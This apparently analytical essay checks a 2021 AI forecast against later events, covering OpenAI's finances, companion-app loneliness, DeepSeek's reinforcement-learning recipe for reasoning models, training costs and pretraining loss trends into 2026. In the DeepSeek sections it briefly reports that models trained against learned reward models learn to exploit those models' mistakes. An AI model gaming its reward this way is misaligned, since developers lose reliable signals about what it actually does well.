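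How quickly GPT-4 paid for itself depends on what counts as its cost, and on whether that is compared with revenue or with gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of running the models. OpenAI's gross margin for 2023 isn't public, so the table applies the 2024 margin of 28% to revenue of $2 billion a year. The 2024 margin is based on revenue of $3.7 billion, from leaked accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and a cost of delivering the service of $2.65 billion, reported by RTTNews. The first two costs in the table are estimates by Cottier and colleagues, and the last is the top of the range that follows from their work.

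| What counts as the cost of GPT-4 | Amount | Days of revenue needed | Days of gross profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final training run | $40 million | 7 | 26 |
| All computing during development, including experiments | $90 million | 16 | 58 |
| The whole project with staff, at the high end | $310 million | 57 | 199 |

On these numbers, Kokotajlo's "within a year or so" was far too cautious for the cost of the training run and about right for the high estimate of the whole project's cost. But the calculation overstates GPT-4's contribution in some ways. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of $2 billion a year only at the end of 2023. Revenue roughly tripled in 2024, so the total for 2023 was probably a little over $1.2 billion, and 28% of that is about $340 million, which would only just cover the high estimate. A good part of the revenue also came from people who would have paid for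 the older GPT-3.5.

Free users are a bigger problem. Most people don't pay for ChatGPT, and in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) infer that OpenAI books the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing, because one report put that spending at about $300 million for 2024 and another put it at more than a billion. If the difference was the cost of free users, the margin for 2024 would shrink from 28% to 6% or 7%. The final training run would then take almost four months to pay off, and the whole project, at the high estimate, more than two years. Kokotajlo wrote only about revenue and training costs, so he still passes the test he set, but by less than the comparison of $2 billion with $40 million suggests.

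### Why OpenAI still loses money

A company can earn back the cost of every model it trains and still lose money every year. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an explanation of this, with made-up numbers, from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. But in 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training the next model, so its accounts for that year show a loss of $800 million.

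Sevilla and colleagues tested whether this was true of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. OpenAI earned about $6 billion in those four months and spent about $4 billion running its models, which left $2 billion in gross profit. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, so GPT-5 didn't earn back its development cost before a successor replaced it.

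Sevilla and colleagues admit that the choice of four months is arbitrary, because nobody can say which experiments belong to which model. Some of the research would also have helped later models. But Sevilla's team assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and RTTNews later reported $19.2 billion from the company's accounts, so the true shortfall may have been larger. GPT-5 would pass Kokotajlo's test on revenue alone, since $6 billion is more than $5 billion.

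The forecast's phrase "training costs" leaves out most of this spending. Final training runs took up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also found low shares at two smaller Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Research and development as a whole cost OpenAI $7.8 billion in 2024, more than twice its revenue.

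| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $2.37 |
| 2025 | About $13 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $1.63 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion (adjusted) | $1.50 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $1.09 |

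The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are from The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and those for the next two quarters are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. "Adjusted" means that OpenAI left out some expenses. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the adjusted loss for the third quarter excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay. Including that pay, the loss was about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

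OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was about $39 billion, far higher than its operating loss. Most of the increase over 2024 came from an accounting charge linked to the company's old corporate structure, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The charge involved no cash, so the operating loss is a better guide to the business.

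A company can train leading models without losses on this scale. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina. The two companies' revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. But this accounting difference can't explain a gap of more than $10 billion in losses.

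Kokotajlo's own comparison, between revenue and training costs, has become even more lopsided. Cottier and colleagues projected from the trend in training costs that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue would cover that in a little over nine days.

### The lonely chatbot user

Kokotajlo wrote that the stereotype of the lonely user would have some basis in reality, and for companion apps it did. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed about a thousand students who used Replika. About 90% scored as lonely on a standard questionnaire, compared with about half of US students in earlier studies. The survey dates from 2021, so the pattern already existed when he wrote the forecast. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become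 deeply attached to one of its characters. The case brought the stereotype to a wide audience.

The picture is less clear for ChatGPT. In a four-week experiment by OpenAI and MIT with nearly a thousand people, published in 2025, those who used ChatGPT most were also lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists classified only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play.

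Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT was conscious, in the sense of having experiences, and two-thirds thought there was at least some chance that it was. People who used it more often were more likely to think so.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the stereotype kept people away from chatbots. It can't have had much effect on ChatGPT, whose growth sped up in the last months of 2024, while the Florida lawsuit was in the news. It may have mattered more for companion apps. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2024, a small fraction of ChatGPT's. That gap doesn't prove that stigma was the cause, since people who want a chatbot's help with work may not want an artificial friend.

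Stigma did affect how people used AI at work. In a survey that the software company Slack published in November 2024, 48% of office workers said they would be uncomfortable telling their manager that they had used AI for common tasks, because they worried about seeming lazy or incompetent, or looking as if they had cheated. This may have slowed open adoption in offices, though some of these workers presumably used chatbots anyway without saying so.

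## 2024 and 2025: models that reason at length before answering

Kokotajlo underestimated both the models of 2024 and the number of people who would use them. In his forecast, that year's models write notes to themselves as they work but soon start producing gibberish. The method starts to work in 2025. By then, he wrote, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and developers prefer to make models "run longer" before answering, as parts of larger systems he called bureaucracies.

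On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Models trained to work this way are usually called reasoning models, and o1-preview was the first to be widely used.

### Chain of thought

Kokotajlo told Collier that what he called "notes to self" in 2021 was basically chain of thought, text in which a model works towards an answer in steps. The term comes from Google researchers, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, five months after the forecast. They put a few problems with worked solutions into the prompt, and the model wrote out its own steps for the next problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, mentions a simpler method from 2022, adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University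 of Tokyo used this method to raise an InstructGPT model's score on a set of school arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%.

Writing out the steps helps because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, about two operations per active parameter. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion parameters on each token, so it performs about 74 billion operations for every token it writes. Writing 10,000 tokens before answering a hard question lets it do 10,000 times as much computation as answering immediately, and each step can build on the results of earlier ones.

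With prompting alone, a model can only imitate solutions that people have written. Developers could also fine-tune a model on worked solutions, but somebody has to write them. The DeepSeek researchers thought that human examples might also keep a model from finding ways of reasoning that people don't use. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems if a computer can check the answers.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

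OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) explains that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought. DeepSeek published a much fuller recipe in January 2025, for a model called R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from the pretrained version of V3, without first fine-tuning it on any human examples. Each training step went like this:

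1. The training program picks 32 questions, such as maths problems with a known answer or coding tasks that come with tests. It puts each question into a short template that tells the model to reason first and then answer, and to mark where each part begins and ends.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, 512 in all. An attempt can be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 late in training.
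3. A simple program scores the attempts. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or runs the model's code on the tests. It also gives a reward for marking the two parts properly. It doesn't judge the reasoning itself.
4. The program compares each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards of all 16 attempts at the same question. The result, A, is the attempt's advantage:

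   A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

5. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. It limits how much a single update can change, and applies a small penalty if the model moves too far from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose all 16 attempts are properly marked, and four are right and earn 1 point while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is 1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. If only one attempt is right, its A is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

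For reasoning, DeepSeek didn't use a reward model like InstructGPT's, because its researchers had found that in long training runs a model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A program that only checks whether two numbers are the same is much harder to exploit.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. It tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths exam for secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can easily mark the exam and guesses are rarely right. R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about five questions in 30 to about 23. When DeepSeek let it answer each question many times and counted only the most common answer, the score was 86.7%. Both results are far above the average for human participants.

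The rewards did not depend on length, but R1-Zero's answers grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. More and more of them included checks of earlier steps or a second approach to the problem. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Both the score and the answer length jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The old limit had probably been cutting off some attempts before they reached an answer.

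Kokotajlo's word "gibberish" describes fairly well how some of this reasoning looked. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, though they often led to the right answer. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but the results slightly worse.

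R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, because its training had covered only problems with checkable answers. To improve R1 in these areas, DeepSeek had to return to fine-tuning and reward models. It used rewards for human preferences in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when trained on them for longer.

### How much better was o1 than GPT-4o?

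When OpenAI announced o1, it compared the model with GPT-4o, then its best general model. The AIME scores below are from *OpenAI o1*, a summary of the launch, and the other scores are from *openai GPT o1* (2024), a Korean blog post.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per question | 12% | 74% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,673 |

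o1 outperformed 89% of human competitors in programming, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), though OpenAI let it submit up to ten solutions to each problem.

These scores are for the full version of o1, which OpenAI didn't release until December. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that the preview available in September ranked only in the 62nd percentile on Codeforces. The gains were also uneven. ARC Prize, which runs a contest of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, tested o1 the same way as earlier models and found only modest scores.

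### Was the forecast late?

Even the full version of o1 came out in 2024, the year in which Kokotajlo predicted the method would fail, so his forecast was several months to a year too slow. For the industry as a whole, 2025 was a good guess. DeepSeek released R1 that January, and strong reasoning models from Anthropic and Google followed in February and March.

Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Another Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that progress had nearly doubled in speed, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Either the date is imprecise or something else had already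 begun to speed up progress.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke the index down by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that reinforcement learning caused both. If so, Kokotajlo's date was too late for OpenAI but about right for Anthropic.

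Kokotajlo's claim about gibberish is more accurate for programs that had to act on their own for long periods. AutoGPT, a popular program from 2023, had GPT-4 set its own tasks and keep notes on its progress, and it often repeated the same steps without getting further. But he didn't foresee that by 2024 notes would work very well for hard questions with a definite answer.

### Diplomacy, or maths and code?

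Kokotajlo was right that developers would train language models by reinforcement learning, but he expected them to use games. In the 2010s, programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go by playing huge numbers of games against themselves. He thought companies would combine this approach with language models by adding games to the training. He picked Diplomacy because it seemed like something a language model could learn. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so winning takes both planning and persuasion.

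Meta announced a program that could do this, Cicero, in November 2022, almost three years before the forecast's date. Cicero played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one. Unlike the system in the forecast, which has a giant multimodal model at its centre, Cicero used a language model with only 2.7 billion parameters and a separate planning program that chose the moves. Kokotajlo told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating". As he remembers it, the program did as well as people only because they didn't know they were playing against an AI, and Meta's tests suggested that players who knew could have tricked it into giving everything away.

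In the same interview, he called his idea that games would produce capable AI agents "totally wrong". Instead, the companies built their own training environments from problems in maths, coding and web research.

One likely reason is that R1-Zero needed millions of scored attempts, and a computer can check a maths answer in a fraction of a second. A game of Diplomacy takes hours, and the result depends on six other players. Maths problems also don't require opponents, whereas the developers in the forecast have to attract many human ones so that the system doesn't learn tricks that work only against other AIs. Companies also had a commercial reason to prefer code and research, since customers will pay for help with both.

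"Totally wrong" still seems a little harsh, because Kokotajlo was right about the kind of reward, though not about the tasks. In a game, as in a maths exam, fixed rules determine who has succeeded, and nobody has to judge the quality of each move. He was also wrong about the form these systems would first take. He imagined bureaucracies of several models working together, but o1 and R1-Zero are single models that each write one long text.

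### Did the gains come from bigger models?

If size did matter less in 2025, the best new models should owe their progress mainly to what happened after pretraining. Outsiders had no good way to check this until OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for AI companies to use loss as a shared measure when setting safety standards. Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shared Anthropic's own losses but warned that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks, one of which is that it would miss what models gain from reinforcement learning.

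Pretraining loss suits this question because developers measure it on the raw model, before any reinforcement learning. Citing OpenAI's post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that chain of thought doesn't lower this loss. If two models have the same loss on the same text but very different abilities, the difference probably comes from later training or how long the models reason.

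Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 gives the numbers from both companies in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

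Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 22 points. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell 14 times as much, but the score rose by only 10 points. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were practically equal at predicting text. Assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as is usual, GPT-4o and o1 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40.5%, compared with 40.6% for o3 and 41.6% for GPT-4.5.

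A gain of 22 points would have taken more than three and a half years at 6 points a year, Epoch AI's rate for models that don't reason. OpenAI released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o.

As with OpenAI's models, the capability of Anthropic's models rose a lot while their loss hardly changed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Most of the improvement came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. Anthropic measures loss on its own data, so its figures can't be compared with OpenAI's.

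*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models. This strongly supports Kokotajlo's claim that by 2025 the interest would lie in something other than size.

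Kaplan was arguing against a competitor's proposal and had a reason to choose striking examples. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. But the OpenAI losses come from OpenAI itself, and o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1 on Epoch AI's public index, close to Anthropic's scores.

### What the losses can't show

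The comparison can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 had both. R1-Zero's results have the same problem, since its answers got longer as it got better. To separate the two effects, a developer has to vary how long a finished model reasons. OpenAI did this for its o1 announcement, and o1's AIME score rose with the computation allowed per question. Longer reasoning therefore explains part of the gain, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

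Three researchers at METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, suggested a related explanation on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use extra tokens, and a model that improves at this can score higher on tests even if its pretraining loss hardly changes. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, but it fits R1-Zero well, because a model that can check its work can gain more from a long answer than one that repeats the same mistake.

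The nearly identical losses make it unlikely that o1 and o3 owed their scores to much better pretraining. They don't prove that the models were the same size as GPT-4o, because loss also depends on the amount of training text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of any of these models.

OpenAI measured the losses on a fairly small sample of its own code, so they may not reflect how well the models predict other kinds of text. Don't Worry About the Vase also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. That could distort the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but probably not comparisons among GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, which all came after the change.

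Larger models also have strengths that a single capability score doesn't show. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered about 62% correctly, compared with 47% for o1 and 38% for GPT-4o. A model can't easily work out a fact it hasn't learned, so it makes sense that a bigger model would do better on this test.

GPT-4.5 is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that lower loss always means a more capable model, but it doesn't show that size is no help. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. We can't tell from the losses how well GPT-4.5 would have done with o3's training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't try this at scale because such training takes a lot of testing and good data, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a large new model. OpenAI was also in a hurry, since Anthropic's models were consistently better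 at coding. Reasoning was the faster way to improve in 2025, though pretraining began to matter much more again in early 2026, when OpenAI's losses started to fall quickly.

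## 2025 and 2026: cheaper training and faster gains from pretraining

Kokotajlo predicted that in 2025 models would be "trillions of parameters big already" and training would be 100 times cheaper than in 2020. He reached the second figure by multiplying a tenfold saving from better methods and data by a tenfold saving from cheaper hardware. The total was probably too low, because he underestimated the saving from methods by more than he overestimated the saving from hardware.

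### Was training 100 times cheaper?

Training became cheaper in the sense that it cost less to match an older model's ability, but the leading models became much more expensive to train.

A tenfold gain over five years equals growth of 58% a year. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year.

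| Source of the saving | Forecast, 2020 to 2025 | Epoch AI's yearly estimate | Compounded over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 10 times | 3 times | About 240 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 10 times | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |
| Both | 100 times | 3.9 times | About 900 times |

On these figures, methods improved 24 times as much as Kokotajlo assumed, and hardware improved a little more than a third as much.

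The figure for methods is very uncertain. In the 2024 study behind it, Epoch AI estimated that the required compute halves every five to 14 months. At 14 months, better methods would have cut the required compute only 20-fold in five years, and the total gain would be about 70-fold, slightly less than Kokotajlo's 100. At five months, methods alone would give a factor of 4,000. Kokotajlo's figure is therefore possible, but only if progress was near the slow end of the range. The hardware figure is more certain, since even 40% a year would give little more than a fivefold gain over five years.

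In 2021, tenfold was a reasonable guess for the gain from better methods. In the best published estimate at the time, OpenAI researchers had found that the compute needed to match an old image recognition network halved every 16 months, or fell about 13-fold in five years. Language models improved faster than image recognition had.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, the base for its reasoning model R1, with an unusually detailed breakdown of its training cost. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China, and priced them at two dollars each, for a total of $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours. On 2,048 chips, all the training would have taken about two months.

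This cost allows a rough check on both halves of the forecast. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3's. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million, or about $15 per 10^18 FLOP, compared with $1.60 for V3. The cost per FLOP therefore fell ninefold in four and a half years, close to Kokotajlo's tenfold and much faster than Epoch AI's trend.

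The two results differ partly because the GPT-3 estimate is based on a chip from 2017, which was already old in 2020. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 handles about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Epoch AI got its 30% by comparing chips at the same precision, so it excludes this gain. Somebody who counts lower precision as cheaper hardware can defend most of Kokotajlo's figure.

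DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most common tests 21 months later, with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. That is an efficiency gain from better methods of about 2.9 times a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's rate. The agreement is partly luck, since GPT-4's compute is itself an estimate and V3 had learned some of its skills from the output of another DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek noted in its report that the $5.6 million covered only the final training and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, data collection and the purchase of the chips. In January 2025, when NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, many commentators nevertheless treated it as the price of building a leading AI model from scratch. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips in all.

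The experiments alone probably cost several times as much as the $5.6 million final run. If experiments took up as large a share of research computing at DeepSeek as at Z.ai and MiniMax, the computing behind V3 cost between $24 million and $46 million. A competitor could not have developed V3 with only $5.6 million. Kokotajlo's claim was about the cost of a training run, so this doesn't count against it.

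### Trillions of parameters, but few of them in use

By 2025 some models did have trillions of parameters. In November 2025 Elon Musk said that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with three trillion parameters, and that Grok 5 would have six trillion. By then, several Chinese companies had released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with about a trillion parameters.

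All the models in the table are mixture-of-experts models. The compute figures follow from the usual formula and cover only pretraining.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta), announced April 2025, never released | Almost 2 trillion | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |
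| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Ling-1T (Ant Group), October 2025 | 1 trillion | About 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI), January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |

In most of its layers, Kimi K2 has 384 experts, and its router picks eight of them for each token. Each token uses only about 3% of the parameters, so training K2 took slightly less compute than training DeepSeek-V3, although K2 is about 50% larger. The unused parameters still have to be kept in memory. Just storing a trillion parameters at one byte each takes at least 13 H100 chips, which limits how large a model a company can afford to offer.

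The forecast's half a trillion parameters in 2023 and its trillions in 2025 are consistent, and both fit what happened, if the first figure counts active parameters and the second counts total parameters. No company is known to have released a dense model with a trillion parameters. Kokotajlo's 2025 prediction was right if it included mixture-of-experts models, but far too high if he meant only dense ones.

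OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders use prices to estimate them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* took this as some evidence that the model was about five times larger. Price is a weak guide to size, though, since a company can also charge more for a model simply because it is better.

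### Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders usually overestimated how much compute the company used. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that some had used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that Anthropic confirmed the figure includes training after pretraining.

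The limit is only twice Kokotajlo's figure for the largest run of 2024, and well below what the biggest runs had already used. Epoch AI estimates about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Kokotajlo's figure was soon ten times too low as a forecast of the largest run anywhere, but for two more years it remained a surprisingly good guide to how much compute a leading model needs.

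"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the statement is compatible with Mythos, the Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 all having used more compute. The Fable models included Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. The statement also covers small, cheap models such as Haiku, which nobody expected to come near the limit. And if Anthropic trained some of its models on the output of larger ones, as Nesov suspects, the smaller model's total may not include the compute used to train the larger one.

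Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that they had about 650 billion active parameters. After McCandlish's statement he lowered the second figure to about 450 billion, with 60 training tokens for each. The formula then gives

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov also assumes that the model uses an eighth of its parameters on each token, so it would have 3.6 trillion in total. The guess could easily be wrong, but it shows that a model with trillions of parameters can stay below the limit.

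McCandlish had a reason to publish the number. Laws in California and New York apply their strictest rules to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering that threshold to 10^25. Evidence that strong models fall below the current threshold helps its case. But the number is unlikely to be an exaggeration, because publishing it gives competitors useful information and a lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules.

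According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better methods now contribute more to the growth in ability than larger training runs do. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a huge amount of computing for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo had assumed that methods and hardware would contribute equally to cheaper training, and Anthropic's account is further evidence that he underestimated methods.

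### What OpenAI's loss figures measure

Better methods should show up in the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. Pachocki reports OpenAI's loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability, and the tester notes the one it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for each of the n tokens in the text, takes the natural logarithm of every probability p, averages them and reverses the sign:

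log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to this score. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news gives the first two losses below and 机器之心 the others, all for code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The last two columns follow from the formula.

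| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The changes in loss look small because most tokens in a program are either easy to predict, like a closing bracket, or close to impossible, like the name a programmer will pick for a new variable. Models improve on the tokens in between, where the right prediction depends on what the code is for. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

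### Did loss really fall seven times faster?

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, plotted the losses of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. After the breakpoint, in February 2026, the second falls by 0.156 a year:

0.156 / 0.022 ≈ 7.1

OpenAI made as much progress in one year as it would have made in seven at the earlier pace. METR left the unreleased model out of the fit, so that model doesn't explain why the second line is so steep. But the line covers less than a year and is based on only a few models. According to Techkoll, the loss fell four to ten times faster than before, depending on how the trend is fitted.

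The result also depends heavily on how slow progress looks in the earlier years, which GPT-4.5 makes harder to judge. Its loss of 0.876 was far below that of the smaller models OpenAI released before and after it, and the first line averages over all of them. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Part of the steep fall in loss therefore only returned OpenAI to the level it had reached in February 2025.

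Across OpenAI's best models, the loss fell by 0.114 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, which took between two and three years, and by almost the same amount from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 21 months. By this measure, progress sped up by much less than a factor of two. But nearly all of the second fall came in 2026, after an unusually long pause of more than a year with no gain, so the recent pace is extraordinary.

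That pattern fits an explanation by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then apply all the improvements it had saved up and use the much larger supply of chips it had built up. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If gw is right, the pace of 2026 will slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements and chips.

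Anthropic's losses offer a partial check, because Anthropic isn't known to have had the same trouble. Its loss on its own data fell from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a rate of 0.043 a year. The rate therefore roughly doubled, though this may overstate the speedup because the later figure relies on an unreleased model. According to Techkoll, METR similarly found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had never stopped falling. The two companies use different data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

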